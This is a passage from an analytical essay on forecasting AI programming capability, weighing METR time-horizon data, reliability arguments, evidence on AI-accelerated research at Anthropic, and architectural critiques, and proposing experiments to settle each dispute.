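In a mid-2025 interview that The Singju Post transcribed, Amodei said that models had made less progress on subjective tasks than on mathematics and code, but he called this "very much a temporary obstacle". The gap may exist because companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and a computer can check whether a program passes its tests far more easily than whether it was worth building.

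METR has since added tasks that require more judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents the new evaluations. They include much longer tasks than before and some open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the new tests and said the weak results on open-ended tasks didn't surprise him.

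Designing an evaluation is much like writing a program from a vague request, because the designer has to decide what would be worth having. The result is therefore a reason not to assume that an agent that can rebuild gotree can also decide what a new tool should do. But the test covers only one kind of design work, and because every model fails it, it can't yet show how fast models are improving.

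Naam looks instead at how AI companies use their own models. OpenAI and Google have both published success rates for tasks of different lengths. He calculates that models reached 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates that convert general capability scores to METR's scale gave horizons 41 and 33 times as long.

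Much of this gap may come from which programmers the times are based on. METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and Naam accepts that a specialist might be up to ten times as fast. Dividing by ten reduces the gaps to factors of about four and three. Even the full factor of 33 is only about five doublings, or 21 months at 129 days each, so AI's performance on real work could be following its benchmark performance with a delay.

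Naam's stronger claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, forecasts that use METR's trend will become less accurate every month. But four months is a short period, and researchers may give a model trickier tasks as they come to trust it, which could keep its success rate on 16-minute tasks flat even as it improved.

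Experts could help settle this with a fixed set of 50 vague requests for internal tools. They would record how long people take to fulfil the requests, then judge each new model's results without knowing who or what produced them. If the horizon on these requests doubled as fast as the horizon on checkable tasks, Amodei would be right that the obstacle is temporary. If it grew much more slowly, Naam's objection would hold even after allowing for the choice of tasks.

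### Whether reliability will improve enough

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that neural networks fail unpredictably on cases unlike those in their training data. In September 2026 he disputed claims that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. His argument about unfamiliar cases is especially relevant to software, which often runs millions of times on inputs its author never considered.

People who expect rapid progress can reply that reliability rises along with the horizon. Under the formula p = h/(h + t), a model with a 16-hour horizon fails about 6% of one-hour tasks, and one with a 160-hour horizon would fail 0.6%. A model would need a 999-hour horizon to succeed at 99.9% of them. Reaching that from 16 hours takes about six doublings, or about a year and a half at 89 days per doubling and three and a half years at seven months.

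This reply assumes that the curve stays accurate for very rare failures, which a sceptic would doubt. METR's data mostly describe tasks that models complete only some of the time. The last failures on easy tasks may have other causes, such as misunderstanding an unusual request, and might not become rarer at the same rate. But human programmers don't get 99.9% of one-hour tasks right at the first attempt either, so companies rely on tests and review, which can also catch an agent's mistakes.

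To test the claim directly, researchers would need to run agents many times on short tasks and report 95%, 99% and 99.9% horizons. It takes about 3,000 successes in a row to be 95% confident that a model's failure rate is below 0.1%. Researchers would also need to check the tasks unusually carefully, because if 1% had faulty tests like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench, even a perfect model would seem to fail about 1% of the time. If 99% horizons grew as fast as 50% horizons, Marcus's objection would be much weaker.

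### Whether AI speeds up its own improvement

If AI makes AI research faster, forecasts that assume a constant doubling time are too cautious. METR examined this inside Anthropic for 11 weeks. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models were by then improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the pace was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

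METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It estimates, with great uncertainty, that the use of AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If that is right, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one, instead of 1.9 times. The researchers still used the models mainly as assistants. In informal polls, staff claimed that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. The gap between that claim and the near doubling of the pace resembles the one that Demirer and colleagues found between code written and software released.

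The shortest timeline is in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. At that point, AI would develop its own successors without human help. The reported speedup also exceeded what some well-informed people had expected. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

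Naam answers that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at released models could argue that the rate had hardly changed, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. The case for a lasting acceleration therefore depends heavily on unreleased models.

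Outsiders can't resolve this from the published report, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions also cover the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR saw no important obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion and changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the investigation.

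Even if the pace of progress doubled, it might not keep rising. A single lasting increase of that size would cut a seven-month doubling time to three and a half months, where it would stay. For the pace to keep rising, each better model has to speed up research by more than the remaining problems slow it down. Naam and Mowshowitz disagree mostly about whether this will happen, and a single year of faster progress can't settle the question.

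An AI company could measure how much AI contributes to its research by randomly assigning some teams to use a year-old model, giving every team the same computing power, and comparing how much their work improved the next model. Repeating the experiment with each new generation of models would show whether AI's contribution was growing. Researchers would probably resist, as many developers did when METR asked them to work without AI, and some benefits would spread between teams. The results would still be much more informative than a poll about productivity.

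### Whether language models need something added

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He favours systems that learn to predict how the world changes. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, has long argued for combining neural networks with program synthesis, using the networks to guide a search through possible programs.

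LeCun's claim is about intelligence in general, so it could be true even if language models came to write most software. Writing a payroll system, for example, doesn't require understanding how objects fall. His view matters more for programs such as robot controllers, and for the last row of the forecast table, than for tools such as `logsum`.

Chollet's view is more relevant here, and existing systems already follow part of it. AlphaEvolve puts a language model inside an evolutionary search, and an ordinary coding agent searches more loosely by running and revising its code. In the esoteric-language tests, GPT-5.4 went from solving almost no problems to solving nearly all of them when it worked this way. People who share Chollet's view can count this as support, since the model alone wasn't enough, but others can answer that the same model solved them without a new architecture once it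 had an interpreter and more attempts.

Testing systems on newly invented programs with unusual rules would help to measure recall, and could also help decide between these views. Researchers would give three systems the same budget for each program: an ordinary coding agent, a systematic search guided by the same model, and a system with a different architecture. If the ordinary agent fell steadily further behind as the rules became stranger, forecasts that extend the current trend would probably be too early for the most original programs. If it kept up, there would be little reason to expect automated programming to require a new kind of model.
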